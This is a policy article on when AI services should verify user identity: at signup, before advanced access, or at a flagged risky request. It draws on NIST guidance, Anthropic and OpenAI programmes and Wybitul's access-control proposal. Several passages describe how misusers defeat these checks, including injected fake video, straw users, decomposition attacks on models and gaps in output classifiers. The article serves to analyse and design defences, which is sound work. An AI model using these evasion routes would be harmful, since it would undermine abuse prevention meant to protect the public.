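# When an AI service should verify identity: at signup, before advanced access, or at a risky request

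## What an identity check does and where in a user's journey it can fall

Identity verification establishes which real person or organisation is behind an account, usually by matching a government document to a live selfie. Banks have long done something similar under know your customer (KYC) rules, which require them to identify customers and assess the risk they pose. AI companies adopted the practice more recently. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now asks some users for a government ID. Its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, lists the purposes as preventing abuse, enforcing its usage policies and complying with the law. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, may also require a check before a customer can use certain products or models, according to its *API Organization Verification*.

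A service can check a user's identity at three main points. A signup check applies to everyone, before or soon after an account opens. A verified-tier check comes later and applies only to users who ask for access with fewer restrictions, and the service completes it before the risky work begins. A request-time check comes later still, when a particular request or a pattern of use looks risky. Checking early burdens many people who would never have caused trouble. Most of them avoid that burden if the service checks late, but a late check only works if the service notices the trouble in time.

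### The steps of a remote check

The check itself can be much the same at signup, before advanced access or at a risky request. The most detailed public account of how it should work is in the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-63-4, whose current version appeared in July 2025. NIST wrote them for federal agencies, and companies may follow them voluntarily. The enrolment volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) splits the check into three parts: identifying the single person the applicant claims to be, testing whether the evidence is genuine and accurate, and testing whether it belongs to the applicant. A commercial check does all three in one session on a phone.

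The check starts with document capture, in which the user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic uses a verification company, Persona Identities, for this step. Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. Both Anthropic and OpenAI require the original physical document, unexpired and legible, and refuse photocopies, screenshots, student cards and mobile driving licences. Temoshok and colleagues place mobile licences in their strongest class of evidence because a computer can verify their digital signature, but a system that works from photographs presumably cannot use that signature.

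Next, software checks whether the document is authentic. It examines the layout and security features, looks for signs of tampering, and compares the barcode or machine-readable strip with the printed text. It should also confirm that the camera is viewing a real card, not a picture of one. The service then compares the name, date of birth and document number with outside records, such as a state motor vehicle department's. Temoshok and colleagues allow an automated document scanner to accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents and to reject up to one in ten genuine ones. The scan alone is therefore weak proof, though other steps will catch some of those errors.

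The live selfie is meant to show that a living person is taking part. An attacker can try to cheat by holding a photograph, a mask or a replayed video up to the camera. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a fabricated video into the data stream, which engineers call an injection attack. Temoshok and colleagues require services to look for virtual cameras and signs of forgery, but acknowledge that these defences do not cover every case.

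Face-matching software then scores how closely the selfie resembles the portrait on the document, and the applicant passes if the score is above a set threshold. Wherever the threshold is set, some honest people will score below it, and these failures are called false rejections. Some services also compare the new face with every face they already hold, to catch one person enrolling twice. NIST permits this but requires a human to review any match before the service rejects the applicant, since the two faces may belong to twins.

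Once a service has a customer's name and date of birth, it can also run watchlist screening, which compares them with sanctions lists or the service's own record of banned customers. Screening uses an identity but does not prove it. AI companies disclose less about this step than about any other. OpenAI mentions "compliance or risk screening" only as part of its checks on businesses.

The check ends with a decision, followed for some people by a retry or an appeal. Anthropic gives users several attempts and then a help form. OpenAI warns that nobody can manually override a result and that it will not give details of a particular decision, although people who fail keep the access they already had. Temoshok and colleagues also advise against telling applicants exactly what went wrong, because a fraudster could use the answer to correct stolen data. But they say services must provide an easy-to-find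 way to resolve complaints, and they recommend "trusted referees", trained staff who can decide a case on its circumstances when the automated process fails.

### How checks differ in strength

"Verified" can mean anything from a code sent to a phone to an in-person interview. NIST grades identity checks by identity assurance level (IAL), with no proofing at all as an option below the lowest level. In its enrolment volume, NIST also grades each piece of evidence as fair (a student card or a phone account), strong (a physical driving licence) or superior (a document whose digital signature the service checks).

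| Level | Minimum evidence | Setting | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One fair, strong or superior item | Remote or in person | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | One fair plus one strong item, or two strong, or one superior | Remote or in person | The above, plus targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents and social engineering |
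| IAL3 | Same as IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the service keeps | On site, with a trained agent present or on video | More advanced forgery, theft and deception |

The usual check for an AI service, one document and one selfie, does not rank high on this scale. A driving licence counts as one piece of strong evidence, which is enough for IAL1, the lowest level, but not for IAL2. A passport can count as superior evidence, but only if the service verifies the signature on its chip; a photograph of its main page counts only as strong evidence. The selfie is more than IAL1 requires, since face comparison is optional at that level. Even so, a check that users find intrusive may provide only enough evidence for IAL1.

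The guidelines also allow a service to check identity in stages, rather than checking everyone fully at the start or checking nobody. The main volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) says that organisations can use anonymous or pseudonymous accounts where a service does not need to know who somebody is. A service can also split its functions so that the less sensitive ones need less assurance. The enrolment volume describes how a user can later move up a level by supplying more evidence, ideally without submitting the old evidence again.

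### What a document can and cannot establish

People discussing identity checks often confuse four separate questions: who a person is, whether the same person is still using the account, whether that person is qualified, and what they intend to do. A properly checked passport establishes only who the person is.

Authentication checks whether the same person is still using an account. NIST defines it as proving control of the authenticators tied to the account, such as a password or a security key. A service can be confident that today's visitor is the one who came last week without knowing who that is. For misuse, it matters more that a service can know who passed an identity check without knowing who is using the account now. A person who passes the check honestly and then gives the password to somebody else is a straw user. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), in the volume on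 authentication, state that the protections are meant to stop credential theft rather than willful sharing, and that very few technical controls can detect sharing. Asking for a fresh selfie later would help somewhat, though a cooperative straw user can supply that too.

Checking a user's qualifications requires different evidence again, such as an employer, a professional record or a contract with the owner of the system under test. A licence shows who an applicant is, but not whether a bank hired her to test the security of its servers. Temoshok and colleagues put decisions about suitability or entitlement outside the scope of identity proofing. OpenAI makes the same distinction. Its programme for security professionals covers work on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and OpenAI tells developers that verifying an identity does not by itself give access to its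 specialist models.

Intent is the hardest to establish, and it also defines the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. No identity document records intent, so a service has to infer it from the requests, the context and the account's history, and the inference can be wrong. Identity does bear on intent indirectly. A person who has given a real name has more to lose, and a ban is harder to escape if the service can recognise the same person next time. These effects on behaviour after the check seem a better reason to verify identity than trying to learn a person's plans from a document.

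### One security tester's journey

A penetration tester, whose clients pay her to break into their systems so they can fix the weaknesses, opens an account with an email address. If the service checks identity at signup, she shows her licence then, before asking the model anything.

When the user then pays by card, the card provides some evidence of identity because a bank issued it. NIST accepts a financial account as fair evidence if the applicant proves control of it, for example by logging in or reporting the amount of a tiny test deposit. Typing in a card number proves much less, since the card may belong to someone else.

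She chooses an advanced model. She needs no special status for much of her work, because Anthropic lets all users of its general models review code, patch known issues and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Other tasks, such as analysing malware or confirming that an exploit works, may be restricted by a classifier, an automated system that sorts requests or outputs by risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that relax these restrictions for security professionals, and a tester who plans ahead would apply at this point. Besides an ID, OpenAI looks at an individual applicant's subscription plan, account security settings and use of hardware keys.

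Suppose she does not plan ahead, and asks the model to test an exploit against a client's server. This is a dual-use request, meaning it could be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. The classifier flags it as risky, wrongly in her case, and the model stops. Anthropic lists authorised penetration tests as an example of work it may block. OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews flagged activity, and it accepts that this will sometimes affect legitimate research.

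When a request is flagged, the service could ask for the user's ID on the spot and let her continue. Anthropic instead directs blocked users to its *Cyber Use Case* form, where they apply to its verification programme. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes applying this way as a security practitioner and receiving approval a few days after registering. The request triggered the block, but the remedy was to apply for a verified tier, and the work had to wait in the meantime. OpenAI notes that even an approved customer must have its programme enabled for the request before refusals fall.

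If the flag was a mistake, she can appeal, but she has to know which decision she is appealing, because Anthropic handles failed ID checks, banned accounts and wrongly blocked requests through different channels. Anthropic (2026) told one member of its programme by email that members have a separate form for suspected false flags, and that some work, including ransomware development, stays blocked whatever a user's status.

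Months later the service may check her again. In the forum post *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, one user reports that OpenAI withdrew the user's approved access in July 2026 because a paid plan had lapsed, and that the user could not pass verification again after resubscribing. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user, who had moved to a new account to meet a security requirement, describes passing the document check but still seeing a message that the identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". Two complaints are too few to show how common the problem is, but the message does not separate identity from eligibility, which leaves an honest applicant unsure which to fix.

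### Four kinds of misuser

A service hopes to keep the tester. The people it hopes to stop are not all alike, and a check timed best for one may be useless against another. NIST classifies attacks on identity checks by method, such as forged evidence, stolen identities and injected video. To decide when to check, it is more useful to consider who the attackers are and how much effort and patience they have.

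An impulsive user acts on anger, curiosity or a passing idea, with little preparation and probably on an existing account. They have a genuine identity document and would pass almost any check. If verification stops them, it does so by delaying them or by reminding them that the request is now tied to their name.

A banned user can return with just a new email address if the service asks for nothing more. An identity check makes returning considerably harder, provided the service keeps some record to compare new applicants against. The obvious way around the check is to borrow someone else's document or have a willing relative complete it.

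Organised resellers sell access, so they need accounts in bulk. A cost that is minor for one person can wipe out their profits, and even IAL1 is designed to limit automated enrolment on this scale. Resellers can respond by paying straw users to enrol, each of whom passes the check with their own face and a real licence.

A well-resourced group, perhaps a criminal organisation or a team working for a state, can spend heavily to get the particular capability it wants. It can buy stolen documents, produce convincing fake video, or set up a company with authentic registration papers. It can also pass a signup check months ahead and leave the account idle until it is needed.

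## The case for verifying everyone at signup

People who favour signup checks argue that nobody can tell in advance which account will cause harm, and that by the time one does, its owner may have gone. If every user verifies their identity at the start, the service knows who they are even if it doesn't catch a dangerous request when it is made.

Governments have taken this idea further than AI companies have. China requires real names for many online services. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau defended the plan by pointing to know-your-customer (KYC) requirements in other industries. Banks, which identify customers when they open an account,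 are the obvious model.

AI researchers make several of the same arguments but usually stop short of checking everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping safeguards on new anonymous accounts, lifting them for enterprise customers, and giving verified scientists, such as virologists, access to dual-use capabilities. This is closer to a verified tier than to a signup check. Anyone who wants to check every chatbot user therefore has to rely on arguments first made about cloud computing or vetted access.

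### Tracing harm to a person

A signup check attaches a name to every request an account makes, including those that look harmless. Someone planning to break into a company might ask about its mail software one day and request a sample phishing email for "staff training" a week later. Neither request would necessarily trigger a classifier. If an attack follows, investigators can ask the provider whose account it was. A service that checks identity only when it flags a request would have no name to give them. The 2024 *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, available in full in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists helping law enforcement obtain records among its purposes.

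The advantage of verifying at signup is limited, because a service that keeps its logs can attach a name to an account's whole history, including earlier requests, whenever the user verifies. Checking at signup adds most when a user is never flagged or abandons the account at the first sign of trouble. Even then, tracing works only if the service kept the requests, the pieces of the work went through accounts it can link, and the person who passed the check made the requests. A careful attacker can spread the work over several services or hire someone else to pass the check.

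The main objection to verifying everyone at signup is that most users never ask for anything dangerous. Imagine a service with 100 million users, of whom one in 10,000 will ever attempt something seriously harmful. A signup check would verify the identities of those 10,000 people and 99.99 million others. If the document scanner wrongly rejected one genuine document in ten, the most that NIST allows, about ten million honest users would fail their first scan. Supporters can answer that preventing a single catastrophic attack might justify this burden. That might be true for a model that could help someone carry out such an attack, but the burden seems hard to justify for a chatbot that couldn't.

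### Keeping banned users out

A banned user loses little if a new account needs only a new email address. The Commerce Department cited the "temporary registration and ease of replacement" of cloud services in its case for the 2024 proposal, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, and note that some AI systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. An attacker who needs that many tries will probably need many accounts too, and an identity check makes each replacement harder to get.

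One argument for verifying everyone at signup, and not only those who want advanced access, is that a banned user could otherwise return at the unverified level. To catch this, the service must keep something that identifies each banned user, such as a document number or a face template. The text in AGORA would have required cloud providers to report how they stop foreign customers who fail verification from opening new accounts, but it let providers choose the method.

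Of the four arguments, this one seems the best suited to resellers and persistent jailbreakers. But a service can get much of the benefit less intrusively by requiring verification only for its most dangerous capabilities. A banned user who returns without verification then regains only ordinary access, so checking everyone at signup is justified only if people can do serious harm with that access.

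### Deterring misuse

People may behave better when they know that a provider can connect their requests to their names. This deterrent is best suited to impulsive users, and with a signup check they know about it before they first think of misusing the service. A request-time check can have a similar effect, but only on requests that the service flags.

Hendrycks and colleagues also call KYC a deterrent, but for a different reason: bad actors would have to pass a strict check to gain access at all. They support the policy by analogy with biotechnology, where access to hazardous materials requires justification and authorisation. The analogy makes deterrence plausible but doesn't show how many AI users a check would deter. Deterrence also depends on users remembering the check and believing that somebody would act on what they typed, and a hacking team working for a hostile state has little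 reason to fear the check or its consequences.

Critics reply that a single check cannot predict later intent, since somebody can verify in January with no bad plans and form them in June. This does not defeat the argument, because deterrence is supposed to influence what people do after the check. But a signup check cannot replace monitoring, since a threat of consequences is weak if the service never notices the misuse. The 2024 proposal would have required periodic checks that customers' information was still accurate. Those checks can detect a new owner, but not whether an existing customer has begun to plan misuse.

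### Complying with laws about who users are

Some laws, such as sanctions and export controls, depend on a customer's identity or nationality. A service that already has this information can comply at once. This could matter for the US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule aims to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

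Under the US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires "robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect ownership, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A data centre that already had good ownership records could start its application on the first day instead of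 spending part of the 90 days finding out who its customers are.

But the argument assumes that the signup check recorded the right fact. A passport and a selfie do not reveal a company's ultimate parent. Nationality can also mislead. The 2024 proposal counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a French citizen on a work trip to Chicago would have qualified. The law can also change after the account opens. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency's earlier view that providing cloud computing was not subject to export controls dates back to a 2009 advisory opinion. A data centre that opened a customer's account under that view had no export-control reason to record the facts that the 2026 rule makes relevant.

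The larger objection is that a universal requirement creates the largest possible store of identity records, which would attract thieves. A rule aimed only at foreigners does not avoid this problem. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for mostly small and medium-sized internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that identifying foreign customers accurately would mean collecting and keeping data on every customer, including Americans. The proposed text at least partly supports this, because it required providers to determine whether each customer was a US person and to exercise due diligence towards those who claimed to be.

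A service can reduce the danger by deleting document images and keeping only the result of the check. The 2024 proposal would have allowed something close to this, since it accepted a description of a document instead of a copy. But three of the four arguments for checking early also support keeping the records, because the more a service deletes, the less it can later use to trace an attacker, recognise a banned user or answer a new legal question.

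### Where early identification exists or has been proposed

Chinese law requires early identification, and the US government has proposed it for cloud computing. Researchers have proposed it for the computing power needed to build advanced AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes know-your-customer checks on buyers as part of a system that could halt dangerous training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues propose export licences that would let governments know where each high-end chip is.

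| Scheme | What it collects | From whom | Before what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's real-name rules | Real identity information, often through a phone number | Users of covered online services | Receiving the service, or publishing through it | Fines for the operator, suspension, loss of licence |
| US cloud proposal of 2024 (AGORA) | Name, address, payment source, email, phone number, IP addresses | Foreign customers and foreign owners of customers | Opening an account | For the provider, at least $250,000 per violation as the civil maximum; up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
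| KYC for compute buyers (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Buyer's identity, and later the chips' location | Buyers of large-scale computing power | Sale or use | Seizure of illicit chips, fines for data centres |
| Chip licences (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The chips, their recipient and any planned transfers | Sellers of high-end AI chips | Export | Fines, criminal charges, a ban on future shipments |

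Article 24 of China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires operators of internet access, phone, messaging and publishing services to obtain users' real identity information when they agree to provide the service, and to turn away anyone who refuses. As passed in 2016, the law set fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for operators that refused to correct a violation or committed a serious one. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and sound, took effect in January 2023. They require providers to authenticate users by phone number, national ID number, business registration code or a state identity service, and forbid them to let unauthenticated users publish. In April 2023 regulators published draft measures on generative AI that repeated the real-name duty. The final version, in force since August 2023, omits that clause, but the earlier rules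 still apply.

An AI service can often meet the requirement with just a phone number, because Chinese mobile carriers must check a customer's identity before they activate a SIM card. The identity documents stay with the carriers, which eases the objection about document stores, but the system also makes it easy for the state to trace a prompt to a person. A phone number is weaker evidence of who is typing than a document matched to a selfie, because anyone with a borrowed SIM card can pass.

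The 2024 US cloud proposal covered services that let customers run their own software, including free trials. That clearly includes rented servers, but probably not an ordinary chatbot. Providers could verify people with documents, other methods or both. They had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. They also had to report within 15 days if they knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

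Under the proposal, a provider could apply for an exemption from the signup check if it ran a programme to detect and respond to "red flags", such as suspicious activity on an account. This suggests that good monitoring could sometimes replace early identification, which weakens the proposal as support for checking everyone first.

The proposal appears to have stalled. AGORA lists it as proposed but not enacted, and the latest event in Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* is the end of the public consultation on 29 April 2024. Two executive orders were behind the proposal, and the one on AI is no longer in force. The other, from January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose the identity checks. A White House notice extended the national emergency underlying that order beyond 1 April 2026, so the department could presumably still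 finish the rule.

Some members of Congress want the department to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Draft text from the U.S. Congress (2026), dated 11 January, would mandate this and have providers share the results with intelligence agencies in cases linked to specified foreign entities. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor, described the duty as "simply verifying the identity of their users" in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole*. A separate bill would let the government license remote access to controlled technology. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the bill passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January. It still needed the Senate's approval then.

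**Large-scale computing.** Al Ramiah and colleagues compare KYC for compute buyers to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying wages. Both act before a violation can happen, and later audits catch what they miss. They would apply their controls above a threshold, and they mention 10²⁵ calculations in a training run, a common figure in regulatory proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues would exempt chip buyers with a good record from licensing if they reported every resale or relocation.

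Early identification is easier to defend for large purchases of computing power than for a chatbot. Few customers need that much computing power, and most of them are organisations that already deal with lawyers and auditors, so the burden on harmless users is small. The purchase is also close to the risky act itself, because renting thousands of chips for months reveals a good deal about what a customer plans to do, far more than opening a chatbot account does.

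## The case for verifying at the moment of a risky request

A service would respond to most requests the same way whoever was asking. For example, it would explain a cake recipe to anyone and refuse all requests for help stealing passwords. People who favour request-time checks conclude that a service should ask who someone is only when the answer could change its decision, which mostly means for dual-use requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or from someone planning to attack it.

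Verifying identity at the moment of a risky request burdens only the people whose requests the classifier flags. However, it depends entirely on the classifier to recognize which requests are risky.

### Wybitul's access-control framework

The workshop paper *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal of this kind. It describes two kinds of mistake a service can make, over-refusals, which block legitimate users, and under-refusals, which give harmful users what they need. Attackers can exploit under-refusals with a decomposition attack, which splits a question that any service would refuse into several that look ordinary. A classifier can search the conversation for signs of who is asking and why, but the user may be lying about both. Wybitul therefore wants services to use evidence that is harder to fake, such as an ID check, an institutional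 affiliation or a government certificate.

The provider first defines content categories, which group sensitive topics by subject and risk. Experts could adapt existing lists, such as the biosafety levels that laboratories use to grade pathogens. These lists usually name whole organisms or compounds, so the experts would have to break them into smaller pieces of knowledge, such as how to obtain a dangerous pathogen, grow it, purify it and run the specialised equipment. They would then rate each piece by how often people use it for harmless and harmful ends. Wybitul notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves, which suggests that such a breakdown is sometimes feasible.

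Each category then gets its own verification mechanism. Wybitul illustrates the idea with pathogen biology:

| Risk | Example | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | A biosafety certificate |

For moderate risks, a provider could use ORCID, a register of researchers, or a commercial service such as Stripe Identity. Wybitul puts the one-off cost at under $2 per user, although the Stripe price in the paper's references starts at $2. An ID check at this level is meant to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. For high risks, Wybitul would rely on existing certificates that show a person can handle dangerous material responsibly.

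The system next has to classify what the model writes. Wybitul considers three designs:

- The provider could train separate models and give each user the one that matches their authorisation. This would be hard to defeat, because the restricted knowledge is missing from the other models, but a provider might have to maintain dozens of them.
- A single model could keep each category of knowledge in its own small module, and the system would check the user's authorisation whenever a module switched on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge inside it.
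- A separate classifier could screen the model's output, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers already do. This is the most practical option, but a classifier has to be fast and so may be less capable than the model it monitors, which gives attackers a gap to exploit.

Finally, the provider decides how to respond. If the classifier places an answer in a restricted category with high confidence, the system can refuse and tell the user which verification would unlock it. In a borderline case, the system can let the model write the answer but log the exchange more closely and review the text before the user sees it. It can also tighten the restrictions on people who repeatedly break the rules.

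Suppose a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need to know, and so might someone trying to alter a virus to evade immunity. The model starts to answer, and the system classifies the subject as high-risk virology. It then checks whether the account has a biosafety certificate on file. If so, the answer continues. If not, the system stops the model and asks the user to complete verification.

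A passport would not be enough here, and a student without a certificate cannot get one mid-conversation, so the check in effect refuses the request and tells the student how to qualify. The same goes for a qualified researcher whose country issues no equivalent certificate, a problem Wybitul acknowledges and would address through regional authorities and temporary manual approval. An on-the-spot check therefore seems practical mainly for moderate risks, where a document and a selfie are enough.

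### How many requests a check would affect

Wybitul argues that the burden could be small. Even if a badly calibrated system required verification for every question about pathogens, it would affect 0.85% of requests. Wybitul says that Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refuse about 0.5%, so companies already tolerate friction on a similar scale.

The 0.85% comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymised conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude. Anthropic grouped the conversations by topic and published each topic's share of the total. Wybitul kept the topics whose names contained terms such as "virus", "bacteria", "immune" or "genom", dropped those containing misleading terms such as "nutri" or "agric", and added up the shares. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

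This estimate is reasonable but rough. The search covered topic names, not the requests themselves. It probably overcounted in some places, since "neuro" was one of the search terms, and missed pathogen questions under broad headings such as homework help. It also left out business customers and developers, who may ask about biology more or less often than the public.

A bigger problem is that the share of conversations that touch on pathogens differs from the share of users who would face a check. Someone who has 100 conversations a year, each with a 0.85% chance of touching on pathogens, has a 57% chance of meeting at least one check. In practice these questions cluster among people who study or work in biology, so the real share of users checked would be much lower than 57%, though probably well above 0.85%. Most of these users would still be checked only once. But a provider that also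 wanted to gate cybersecurity and chemistry would have to count the users who ask about those subjects too.

Nobody has tested the framework as a whole. Wybitul calls it a high-level proposal and says none of the three designs has been validated for sorting content into these risk categories. The design with separate modules is entirely theoretical.

### Whether honest users are left no worse off

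Wybitul claims that verification can be a "strict improvement" if a service asks for it only where it would otherwise refuse. An honest user can accept the refusal, as they must now, or verify and get the answer, so they are no worse off. Wybitul adds that this need not reduce safety, because the provider can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries.

The argument works as long as the service keeps refusing the same requests as before, which it may not do. A company loses more goodwill by refusing a legitimate customer outright than by asking for ID. A company that can ask for ID might therefore refuse more often, or put less effort into reducing false flags. Some people who would once have got an answer immediately would then have to show a passport.

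Helping honest users can also conflict with keeping answers from dishonest ones. A demanding check, such as a biosafety certificate, helps few of the people whom the service wrongly refuses. An easy check releases previously restricted answers to anyone with a driving licence, including a straw user. The easy check might therefore leave every user better off and the victims of an attack worse off.

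Wybitul claims a "strict improvement" only for checks that reduce over-refusals. Using checks to prevent under-refusals means requiring verification for knowledge that people can now get freely, and Wybitul accepts that this would burden honest users even if the system were perfect. This matters because the best-known deployed system uses checks at least partly to prevent under-refusals. Under the rules that OpenAI set for its Codex coding agent in February 2026, users got advanced cybersecurity capabilities by default once they logged in, but those who frequently used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep access.

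### Rerouting and verification in Codex

OpenAI introduced these rules with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The system card, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, describes two automated monitors. A fast classifier picks out content about cybersecurity. A reasoning model then sorts this content into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use, or harmful actions such as stealing credentials. OpenAI routes some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, records strikes against each account, and has experts review some cases.

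*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's guide based on OpenAI's documentation, reports that OpenAI rerouted suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older model. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could reroute all of its requests. This lasted until the user resolved the flags through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's vetting programme for security work, or until the restriction expired.

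Some users did not know at first that they were being rerouted. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying Codex customer says they noticed on 12 February that the model had become slower and felt different, then found GPT-5.2 named in the logs. The customer later reported the same problem despite having verified. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user quotes OpenAI as saying it planned to notify people when it rerouted them and give them a link to verification. By late April, Vaughan was describing a visible notice in Codex.

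With GPT-5.5, OpenAI later showed users a notice when it flagged their chat for possible cybersecurity risk. The notice suggested rephrasing the request if the flag seemed wrong, and linked to Trusted Access for people who needed authorisation for security work. OpenAI therefore asked for proof of identity when it flagged the chat, but let users decide whether to provide it.

In June 2026, OpenAI described a different arrangement for some GPT-5.6 models, in which Codex would pause while an additional automated check ran, then either continue the answer or withhold it. A user who didn't want to wait could retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user. But in November, OpenAI still listed rerouting among the restrictions that even approved security professionals might meet.

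### Temporary loss of API access

OpenAI uses a blunter measure for developers who build products on its models through its API. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when suspicious activity passes a threshold, the company may temporarily withdraw access to the model, and further requests return an error. If the developer sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. For customers with an agreement that OpenAI will not retain their data, it can also block a single request, sometimes after part of the answer has arrived.

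The restriction normally lasts seven days, and customers who think it is a mistake can ask support to lift it sooner. OpenAI does not let them regain access immediately by passing an ID check, so it restricts access at the time of a request without the verification that Wybitul would add. The restriction does show that a service can single out a risky user without necessarily knowing their name, since an identifier can presumably be a pseudonym.

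### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI applies the same principle to age in ChatGPT. It began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). OpenAI explained during the rollout that a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age. The model can also use the general topics a person discusses.

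If the model predicts that a user may be a minor, ChatGPT keeps the account active but turns on protections for teenagers, which reduce content such as graphic violence and sexual or violent roleplay. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that adults placed in this version by mistake can verify with Persona, the company that also runs Anthropic's checks. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Other users don't need to verify unless they receive a separate notice that they must, perhaps because of age-assurance laws.

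Because of this default, a false flag in ChatGPT harms an adult much less than losing an account would. An adult who only wants help with a spreadsheet may never need to correct the mistake. OpenAI also limits what it learns, which works because the service only needs to know the user's age. Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but no image. Users may cover the number on their ID before photographing it.

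### Anthropic's selective checks

Anthropic began asking selected Claude users for identification in April 2026. Business Today (2026) reported that the company said it did so in a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse. In June, Anthropic announced a new privacy policy covering these checks, to take effect on 8 July. Techzine reported that the policy applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to business subscriptions.

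By then Anthropic was describing the checks as part of an appeals process. A spokesperson said the checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and let those users appeal instead of facing suspension, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*.

An ID can help with some appeals more than others. If Anthropic suspects that one person is running hundreds of accounts, a document and a matching selfie are useful evidence that a real individual owns the account in question. They would not resolve a suspicion about malware, because that depends on what the user intended.

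Anthropic's public wording also allows for more checks than its spokespeople have described, as the Miami Herald pointed out. Anthropic tells users that they may see a verification prompt when they try to use certain capabilities or during "routine platform integrity checks", which need not follow a suspicious request. The company may well be checking only the few people it says it is.

### One request or an account's history

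These systems respond to two different things. Some react to a single request, and others to a pattern that builds up over time.

| System | Trigger | Immediate effect | What verification can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, single request (Vaughan) | One suspicious request | A weaker model answers it | Reduce later restrictions |
| Codex, account level (Vaughan) | Repeated flags | A weaker model answers everything | Lift the restriction |
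| API (OpenAI) | Suspicious activity above a threshold | A user or organisation temporarily loses the model | Nothing immediately |
| ChatGPT age prediction (OpenAI) | Signals from the account over time | Teenage protections | Remove them for adults |
| Claude (SC Media) | A flagged account | A request for ID | Support an appeal |

Wybitul's framework is mainly about single requests. That suits a question whose answer could be dangerous by itself, because the service checks the user before showing the answer. But OpenAI argues in its system card that the most serious cyber risks are better judged as campaigns than as separate actions. An attacker may need dozens of steps, few of which will look alarming alone. Looking at the account's history can reveal the pattern, and also lets the service overlook one odd question from an otherwise ordinary user.

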